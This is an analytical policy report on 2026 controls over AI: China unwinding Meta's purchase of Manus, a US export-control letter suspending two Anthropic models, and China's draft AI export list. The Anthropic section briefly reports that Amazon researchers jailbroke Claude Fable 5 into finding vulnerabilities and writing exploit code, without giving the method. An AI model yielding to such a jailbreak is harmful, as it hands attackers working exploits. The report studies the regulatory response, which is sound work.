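In March Xiao and the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, went to Beijing to meet the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, and then could not leave the country. Accounts differ on how formal the restriction was. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* reported that the authorities had barred both men from leaving. The Wall Street Journal, as Chambers reads its report, described guidance rather than a formal ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was unaware of the matter. The difference probably meant little to two founders who wanted to stay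 on good terms with Beijing, although informal guidance leaves no written order to challenge.

On 27 April the NDRC announced in one sentence that it was prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

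### No finding of unlicensed export

The review began partly under export-control and technology-transfer law, but the NDRC's office for foreign-investment security review issued the prohibition. Under measures in force since 2021, this office can stop a foreign investor from taking control of a Chinese business in fields such as "important information technology" and "key technologies". The measures also cover indirect investment. Chambers infers that officials treated Manus as one continuous project that had begun in China, which would explain how an American purchase of a Singaporean company came under Chinese investment law. The office can order the parties to undo a completed deal, and they cannot appeal.

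No Chinese authority has publicly found that Manus exported technology without a licence. Morgan Lewis believes that officials preferred the security review because the catalogue had no entry for agents or large language models, and because export-control law gave them no power to reverse a sale. That seems the most likely explanation, because the catalogue's entries on "interactive interfaces" and recommendation fit a general-purpose agent poorly.

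Some Chinese lawyers thought the catalogue might apply anyway. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, Jason Jia of Zhong Lun thought that the way Manus learned users' preferences brought it under the restrictions. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners thought that its planning and memory software might match restricted items, so moving the code to Singapore could have attracted regulators' attention. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) also lists export control among the likely reasons for the block. The decision came without reasons, and these lawyers' opinions do not establish a violation.

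Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote instead that the law required the companies to declare the takeover and that Manus had not done so. Zhu Youping, a researcher at an NDRC institute, made the same complaint and added that regulators look at where a company's technology, data and talent came from, regardless of where it is registered. These comments, both reported by Asia Times, are the closest thing to an official explanation.

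The choice of law affects which step creates legal risk for a developer. If the catalogue had covered Manus's software, the company would have needed a licence to transfer it from Beijing to Singapore, and any offence would have been committed months before Meta made its offer. Under the security review, the step that mattered was the sale.

Declaring a sale in advance would have meant a long wait. Zhou lists a preliminary review of 15 working days, a general review of 30 and a special review of 60, which officials can extend. The three stages total 105 working days, or about five months, compared with 45 working days for the two official stages of a technology-export licence.

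### Undoing a completed deal

Meta had barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems by early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders were then seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete data that some of them had generated since 29 December (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026).

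Tencent, HongShan and other investors bought Manus back from Meta, which recovered its money, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had reportedly paid. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that regulators had achieved their aim and that Chinese capital now dominated Manus's ownership.

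Most of the team seems to have stayed abroad. In December, Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported that Manus still had more than 100 employees in Singapore, its base for overseas business, and remained in Japan and San Francisco. But it was also developing a product for China, and all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. The published order did not require anyone to bring the existing staff or source code back.

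The reversal restored Chinese ownership of Manus but may not have restored secrecy. Chambers points out that a buyer can return shares more easily than it can erase shared data or separate merged teams. Meta owned Manus for about five months before it cut off the staff's access, and the reversal cannot undo what its engineers learned in that time. A government trying to reverse a transfer of closed weights would similarly struggle to check that no copy remained.

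### What officials could still reach

Beijing could block the purchase of a company no longer based in China because the founders, and perhaps the buyer, still had something to lose there. Tech Brew had doubted that Beijing could do so when the NDRC issued its order. Morgan Lewis argues that enforcement depends on how many ties to China remain, including the founders' families, the company's remaining staff or data in China, and the buyer's business in the Chinese market.

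Officials restricted the founders' travel a month before the order, which suggests that the restrictions were part of this pressure. In August, according to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift them, and that regulators had promised not to disturb the company's operations once it separated from Meta. Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September, and Lianhe Zaobao reported in October that the restrictions on both men had ended. It is unclear how much the restrictions influenced Meta, which had its own reasons to avoid a dispute with Beijing and little use for a subsidiary whose chief executive could not travel.

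The company had therefore moved its offices and most of its work out of China but remained exposed to Chinese pressure. Officials would have had less leverage if Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore in March, though the two might then have been unable to return home safely. China would find it much harder to pressure a developer whose founders have no family or property in the country and whose buyer does no business there.

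### Exit limits on AI staff

Staff at other Chinese AI companies face travel limits even when no sale is involved. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before going abroad. In September it reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, stresses that travel requires approval but is not completely banned. China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

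In the Manus case, officials restricted two founders during a dispute over one deal and lifted the restrictions once the parties had unwound it. The reported approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek apply before anyone has agreed a sale or broken a rule. They are also more relevant to training, because both companies train large models. A developer could have its checkpoint and chips ready in Malaysia and still be unable to send the engineers who know how to fix a failing training run.

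Since 15 September the authorities have also had a written rule, Article 4 of the State Council's Decree 841, that lets them stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026)). They need not tell the person if doing so could harm national security or an investigation (Associated Press, *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026)), so an engineer might learn of a ban only at the airport.

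The Han Kun lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the decree does not require everyone to get permission to travel. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security organisation, considers Article 4 a clear legal basis for measures like the one reported against Manus's chief executive. Exit bans also make up for the weakness of China's fines against transfers within a company, because a ban restricts the responsible employee just as much whether or not the company made a profit. A ban has no immediate effect on staff already abroad unless they come back.

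### A sale and a training run

There is good reason not to read too much into the reversal. Manus built its agent on other companies' models and had no foundation model (a large general-purpose model) of its own, so officials had no half-trained model to keep in China. Meta mainly bought software for directing models, a customer base and a skilled team. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, concluded that Beijing feared the transfer of a Chinese-origin capability to an American technology company.

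The authorities' conduct supports this narrower reading. They took no public action when Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and they let it keep its headquarters there after the reversal. A Chinese developer that moved a training run to its own data centre in Malaysia, without giving any foreign investor control, would probably fall outside the security review.

But large training runs are expensive, and a developer might seek foreign investment to pay for one. Under the security-review measures, an investor with less than half the shares can still have "control" if it can materially influence the company's technology, staff or finances. A foreign backer that insisted on moving the engineers abroad might meet that test. The ministries also proposed in October 2026 to add agents and large models to the catalogue, which may close the gap (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI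 models abroad, state media says* (2026)). Officials could then object to the move even without a sale.

### Founders and investors

Before the block, people in China's technology and investment circles praised Manus for leaving, Chinascope reported, while analysts noted that the authorities feared other companies would follow. After the block, the law firm Withers called the decision an alarm for Chinese technology companies and foreign investors in its *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). The NDRC's spokesman tried to reassure them by denying that it had ever required Chinese technology firms to refuse foreign investment, according to Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*.

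Morgan Lewis warns investors that relocating a company may now increase its risk. If Beijing shows that it still has power over a company in Singapore, US regulators have a reason to treat that company as Chinese and restrict American investment in it. The firm suggests licensing the technology or forming a joint venture as alternatives.

Meta had already paid Manus's backers when it bought the company, and those who joined the buyback soon owned shares in a business with a much higher valuation. After the relaunch, Xiao wrote that he had expected the company's journey to end as a footnote, but that it might now have a chance to write a chapter.

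Researchers at other companies may be less willing to wait for a good outcome. Bloomberg's September report, as retold by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, suggested that the travel limits could force ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Engineers who leave before officials consider them important do not need permission to go, though they take less experience with them.

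## The US order against two Anthropic models, June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred the American developer Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used an is-informed letter, which took effect on receipt. The department acted much faster than Chinese officials, who took almost four months to order the reversal of the Manus sale. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by a law professor, the US order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

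### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, could use it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

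Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed.

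The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic promised to comply but called the order a misunderstanding. Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, and on Monday Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials in Washington.

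On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Export controls still applied to Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

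The department lifted the remaining restrictions on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the first letter (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

### The terms of the letter

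Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) gives the clearest account of the first letter and quotes its main sentence. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", meaning approval for a specific application, before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located". It expressly included deemed exports, so it covered foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices in California. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations and set no end date.

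Anthropic described the order as covering every "foreign national", but the letter said "foreign person", which covers fewer individuals. Under that wording, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept using both models. The term covers more companies, because it normally includes any company incorporated abroad, even one wholly owned by an American parent. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights to a foreign subsidiary.

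These terms were much stricter for an individual developer than the 2025 control on closed weights would have been:

| | ECCN 4E091 (January 2025) | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Weights sent to the developer's own site in Britain | No licence if the site met the security standards | Licence required |
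| The developer's foreign staff | Permanent employees exempt | Licence required |
| Time to comply | About four months | None |

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA. The section lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, such as by informing a person that they need a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

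No public notice preceded the department's letter, so the department may have skipped a required step. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on what basis the department could bypass consultation between agencies and public notice (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They understood the same section to require both before the department identifies an emerging technology.

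The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. If a court rejected the emerging-technology ground, section 744.22(b) might still support at least part of such an order, because it also covers unlisted items.

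An is-informed letter can bind a single company because the published regulations already contain the prohibition. BIS only has to notify the company that a transaction falls under it. From then on, the company can't claim it didn't know, and going ahead without a licence is a violation. Companies that have not received a letter are unaffected, even if they sell a very similar product.

BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern specific customers, that the government does not publish them, and that a public rule often follows. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered nearly everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it.

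A letter is also faster than a rule because few people have to agree to it. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. ECRA also exempts export-control decisions from most of the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review agency decisions. A company challenging a letter therefore usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

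### What the models were technology for

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue such a broad order. Technology can be controlled only if it is for some other item, and Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick had not named one. BIS had also never applied the term "technology" to a whole model rather than its weights.

Rozenshtein suggests that the models' answers could qualify, since an explanation of how to build or use controlled hacking software is arguably information "necessary" for that software. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no category of answers. This weakens the theory, because most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking.

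### Whether using a model is an export

The department also had to treat remote use of a model as a "release" of its technology. Customers of Fable 5 send requests and receive answers, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. Its advisory opinions on cloud computing supported the same reading. Mayer Brown adds that the House is unlikely to have passed the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already control remote use, though legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt.

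The department's best reply is probably that distillation could transfer part of what makes a model valuable, even if each answer reveals very little. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code, which is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison works for a Canadian using Fable 5 in Seattle but is less helpful for one in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But the customer in Toronto receives only text the model has produced, not the model in any form, so the government would still have to show that the text was controlled.

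### Why the order covered every country

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also applied to Britons, Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown considers the finding of risk defensible, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it considers it unprecedented to use that finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

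The department could argue that an order limited to China would be easy to evade, because Chinese intelligence officers can open an account through a company in any country. This argument supports checking customers everywhere, but only weakly supports excluding Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, whom the company can identify and supervise. Lutnick in effect conceded this two weeks later, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction.

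### The government's defence

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, the company refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. An official gave Axios another reason on the day of the letter, saying the government needed perhaps a few weeks to strengthen its own systems before the model became widely available.

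Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence because of this jailbreak would have achieved little, since a Chinese company already offered a model that could do the same work.

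The government had a stronger case for restricting Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A foreign intelligence service that obtained its weights would not have to get past Fable 5's safeguards. A licence requirement for sending those weights abroad would have been much easier to defend than one for using Fable 5 for routine tasks such as correcting a spreadsheet.

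At the July hearing, Kessler neither confirmed nor denied a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. The department has not published the evaluation. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That account fits poorly with an emergency, but officials may have had other evidence.

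An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how officials could compel the next company to take part. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a company's models, and that developers tempted to ignore the order now knew this.

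OpenAI had already limited a model's release without receiving a letter. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial retreat, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to do so. Members of both parties criticised this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government now makes major policy in private letters to single companies.

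### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down, and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

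Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the economic emergency law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The emergency law bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion claimed that the models and their answers qualify. That argument may have been the weaker one, because Lutnick had based the order on ECRA, which contains no such exemption.

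The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on its legality. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an undated investor newsletter, still describes the legal basis as untested. A court could dismiss the case as moot, since there is no longer an order to strike down. Legion's best answer would be that the government could do the same again. It could cite Lutnick, who reserved the right to adjust the requirements when he wrote his second letter, and Kessler, who told Congress that BIS still has the tools.

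Developers don't know whether such an order is lawful. Anthropic regained its models by negotiating, and no court had ruled by then. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what opportunity a company has to rebut the evidence or appeal (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Their question suggests that there was little procedure in June.

### Research inside Anthropic

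The order interrupted some of Anthropic's own use of the models, but little is publicly known about how much. Foreign staff who were neither permanent residents nor otherwise exempt lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic did not give the number of people affected or mention a delay to its research in either of its statements.

Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that the restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic was still able to train a new classifier during the ban, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has not said whether it did this without its foreign staff or had them work only on the classifier.

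The second letter let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 again for the last four days, but not Fable 5, although the two share the same underlying model and Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. The exemption made sense only if officials thought of the models as separate products, but someone who works directly on weights may not be able to tell the two products apart.

The order probably disrupted research only modestly, because it did not cover Anthropic's other models and lasted less than three weeks. A similar order covering a model still in training would be far more disruptive. Foreign engineers could not inspect the model's checkpoints or repair a failing run, and the company would have to continue with only the specialists who were US citizens or permanent residents.

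In its prospectus that autumn, Anthropic warned that the government could take similar action again and that this could significantly harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Sending the weights abroad

The order was about access to the models, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic was planning to move abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, stresses that the weights of such models stay on servers in the United States while customers abroad use them remotely. But the letter's terms would also have stopped such a move. Copying the weights to a data centre in Norway would have been an export to a "destination worldwide", even if Anthropic owned the data centre and sent only American engineers to run it.

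The strongest objections to the June order would not much help a developer that wanted to train abroad. Critics mostly argue that a customer who reads a chatbot's answers has not received the model, but a data centre that receives the weights plainly has. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. The developer also could not rely on the exclusion for published material, since selling access to a model does not publish its weights.

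It could still object that the government had not explained what the weights are technology for, or that a data centre in an allied country posed no special risk of diversion. The second argument would be fairly strong for Norway and weaker for a country where Chinese companies have a large presence in the data-centre business. A court might also defer to officials on intelligence risk, particularly if the evidence was secret.

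A developer that already had a copy of the weights in Norway when a letter arrived would be in a better position, but would still face restrictions. The letter of 12 June did not order anyone to delete existing copies, so American engineers at the site could probably have kept using one. The developer would have needed a licence to show the weights to a Norwegian colleague, pass them to a local company or send them on to Sweden.

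No other US export-control instrument works as quickly. BIS sent the letter three days after the models' release and gave Anthropic no time to prepare. At the average processing speed of fiscal 2025, a licence application filed that evening would have taken until mid-August. But the speed helps only if officials learn of a relocation in time. In June they learned of the jailbreak from a company that had tested the model. They might learn of a relocation from a cloud provider or chip supplier, since equipping a data centre takes months. The final transfer of a checkpoint, however, can take less than a night.

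### Letters for unfinished models

A letter under section 744.22(b) can cover any item subject to the EAR. If weights count as technology or software, that includes a checkpoint on a server in Texas as well as a released model. BIS would not have to wait for the training run to reach 10^26 operations, as it would have under 4E091, so a letter could have closed the gap that let a developer export a checkpoint just before that point.

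One legal objection might be easier to answer for an unfinished model. Mayer Brown asked what the controlled information is for. If the finished model counts as software or technology, BIS could reply that the checkpoint is information engineers need to develop it. This argument is untested, and a judge might find it circular.

The government would find it harder to make a factual case against a model still in training. In June, officials could point to something Fable 5 had done. A model halfway through training may not yet be able to find serious software flaws, and it has usually not had the later training that makes it a useful agent. BIS would have to argue from what the developer's previous model could do, or from forecasts of the new one's performance. That may be enough to find an "unacceptable risk", a phrase that leaves officials a great deal of judgement.

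BIS would also have to know that the model exists and describe it well enough for the company to obey. Lutnick could name two products with public launch dates, but a training run may have only an internal code name. It also produces a new checkpoint every few hours, so a letter would need to cover all versions of the model, including later ones. Otherwise, a company might argue that further training had made the named model a different item.

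The government will probably learn about advanced models earlier than it used to. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test them before broad release. This probably means models near the end of training. A developer could therefore move a half-finished training run abroad before that testing began, unless officials had learned of its plans from someone else.

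### Whether a departing company would obey

Anthropic obeyed within hours, although it thought the order unjustified. It also cut off American customers, which the letter did not require, because it could not separate them from foreign ones. This is good evidence that a company that intends to stay in the United States will obey such a letter. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, its latest valuation was above $900 billion, and American courts could reach nearly everything it owned.

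A company that planned to leave the United States would have less reason to protect its future relations with Washington. Its directors and engineers would still face prosecution if they stayed in the country or wanted to return. The company would also still need chips that are subject to US rules wherever they are, and BIS could cut off further supplies by putting it on the Entity List. Beijing had similar leverage over Manus's founders once they returned to China.

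BIS could send a separate letter to the cloud company that stores the weights, so it would not have to rely only on the developer to comply. Amazon or Google would have no reason to risk prosecution to help a customer evade the order, and either could refuse to carry out the transfer. A developer that kept its checkpoints on its own machines would be harder to stop this way, though it would still need network operators and a site abroad.

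A company determined to move its weights abroad has the best chance of doing so before it receives a letter. Until then, sending closed weights to an allied country normally needs no licence and is no offence under the rules on which Lutnick relied. The June order may have made moving early more attractive. The five senators warned that developers and customers who cannot predict the next restriction will "plan around that uncertainty". Woodward and Rogoyski found that businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access with no contractual remedy, and recommend that those countries negotiate guarantees of access. A developer with many customers there might put a copy of its next model in Europe before US officials object, though the weights would remain subject to US law and a later letter could still stop its foreign staff from using them.

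## China's draft AI list and the US rule on remote computing, October and November 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries proposed restricting the export of large AI models. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department deleted ECCN 4E091, its unenforced export control entry for closed model weights, and tightened the rules on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use.

### The entries in the draft

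China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry asked for comments on 40 additions to the technology catalogue, 23 on AI and the rest on solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to the official answers to reporters in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

The entries that matter most for a training run concern large models, agents and computing clusters. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives their thresholds:

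| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Models that provide services after training on "important data"; core technology of models with at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Technology for planning tasks of 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 or more agents, or using 200 or more outside tools, if it also meets set accuracy levels; fast decision systems that beat 90 per cent of people at standard games |
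| Computing clusters | None | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, with related provisions on fast connections, fault tolerance, communication scheduling and mixing types of chip |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bears directly on national security or the most vital parts of the economy, and important data is a broader, lower category. A developer that trained a model on core data could not export the model even with a licence. Most commercial language models are more likely to fall under the restricted entry.

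A model needs to meet only one of the three numerical tests. The first uses the same figure as the abandoned US control, 10^26 operations. The other two, based on parameter count and ranking, would cover models that the US entry missed. A model with 2 trillion parameters can take relatively little computation to train if it uses only a fraction of them for each token. A ranking doesn't depend on training computation, and Anthropic's 2026 models showed that even a frontier model can need fewer than 10^26 operations.

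However, a ranking is an awkward basis for a licence. It is unclear whose ranking would count, a model can drop out of the top ten within weeks of its release, and an unfinished model has no ranking.

荣 lists three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to export it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The restriction would not cover it because DeepSeek has published its weights.

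Two other entries might affect general-purpose models. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A strong language model can do some of both. If officials applied the first entry to such a model, its developer could not get a licence to export it. The ministries more likely have specialised tools in mind, since the draft deals with large models separately, but a developer would want that confirmed before moving anything abroad.

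The cluster entry could affect a developer whose model falls below every threshold. 荣 explains that a Chinese company would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software plan for a 10,000-card computing centre to the Middle East or Southeast Asia. It would also need one to transfer its cluster-management source code to a foreign party. Engineers rely on this software to keep a large training run going when chips fail, so leaving it behind could add months of work.

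### Deployment, remote access and open weights

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. If the servers are part of the company's own overseas cloud, or the risk is similarly manageable, the company could use "automatic licensing", a simplified procedure that the ministry says would basically let companies export as soon as they file.

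The controls would not cover customers abroad who use a model through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange requests. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had required a licence before foreigners could use Claude Fable 5 at all. Beijing had considered going further. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

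The ministry would also leave out "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices. This is harder to reconcile with its main question, because a model that runs on a phone in Jakarta has left China. Officials presumably consider models small enough for a phone to be low-risk.

The controls would not cover model weights or other technology already made public through open release or academic papers. Releasing restricted technology openly for the first time would count as an export but would qualify for automatic licensing. A Chinese developer would therefore have to file before publishing a model with 3 trillion parameters, whereas US rules normally let an American developer publish one without asking permission. The filing would give Chinese officials advance notice of the release, and a company might hesitate to publish if they objected informally.

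The exclusion would cover only what a company has published. Moonshot AI could take Kimi K3's public weights to Malaysia and train them further, but it could not rely on the exclusion for an unreleased successor or for private training software. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI entries as ranging from model weights to chip designs. On that reading, the list would cover both a checkpoint and the method for producing it.

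### Registration since 16 October

The list was still a draft when comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had set no date for a final version. Among earlier revisions, the TikTok-era changes took 25 months from consultation in July 2018 to adoption, the 2023 catalogue took about a year, and the July 2025 changes on battery technology took about six months. If the AI entries take a similar length of time, they could become law between the spring of 2027 and late 2028.

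Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any listed technology on the commerce ministry's website before they export it. This duty has applied since the day of the announcement. It also covers exports that were already under way that day, so a developer that was sending checkpoints abroad in stages would have to register the rest.

Under the announcement by 商务部, exporters must register when they:

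- transfer ownership of a technology to a party abroad;
- license technology from China for use abroad;
- come under the ownership or control of a foreign party, or their technology does;
- receive notice from the ministry that some other kind of export requires registration.

The third case closely matches the sale of Manus to Meta. If the rule had been in force in 2025 and Manus's software had met the thresholds for agents, the company would have had to tell the ministry before closing the sale.

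On the form, exporters identify themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the deal's expected value. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement does not require them to wait for approval, so registration by itself should cause little delay. But it gives officials advance warning, which they lacked when Manus moved to Singapore, and time to use other powers such as the security review or a travel restriction.

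Whether a company has to register when it moves a model abroad internally depends on how it arranges the move. A Beijing developer that licenses a model to its Malaysian subsidiary is licensing technology for use abroad and has to register. If the Beijing company itself rents the Malaysian servers and keeps all the rights, it has arguably neither transferred nor licensed anything. The ministry could extend registration to that arrangement by issuing a notice under the fourth case.

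### A Chinese run halfway through

Suppose the draft becomes law unchanged, and a Chinese developer wants to move a training run to Malaysia when it is 45 per cent complete, at 9 × 10^25 operations. If the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, the restricted entry would cover its checkpoints from the first day, because the parameter count doesn't grow during training. The developer could not use the gap in the US control of 2025, which let developers export a checkpoint freely until its training reached 10^26 operations.

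A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would still have that gap. Until it was ranked or reached 10^26 operations, the developer could probably send the checkpoint to Malaysia without a licence if it contained no important data. The run would then pass the threshold there without anything else leaving China. Later exports, such as a listed piece of cluster software that engineers in Beijing wrote to repair the run, could still need a licence.

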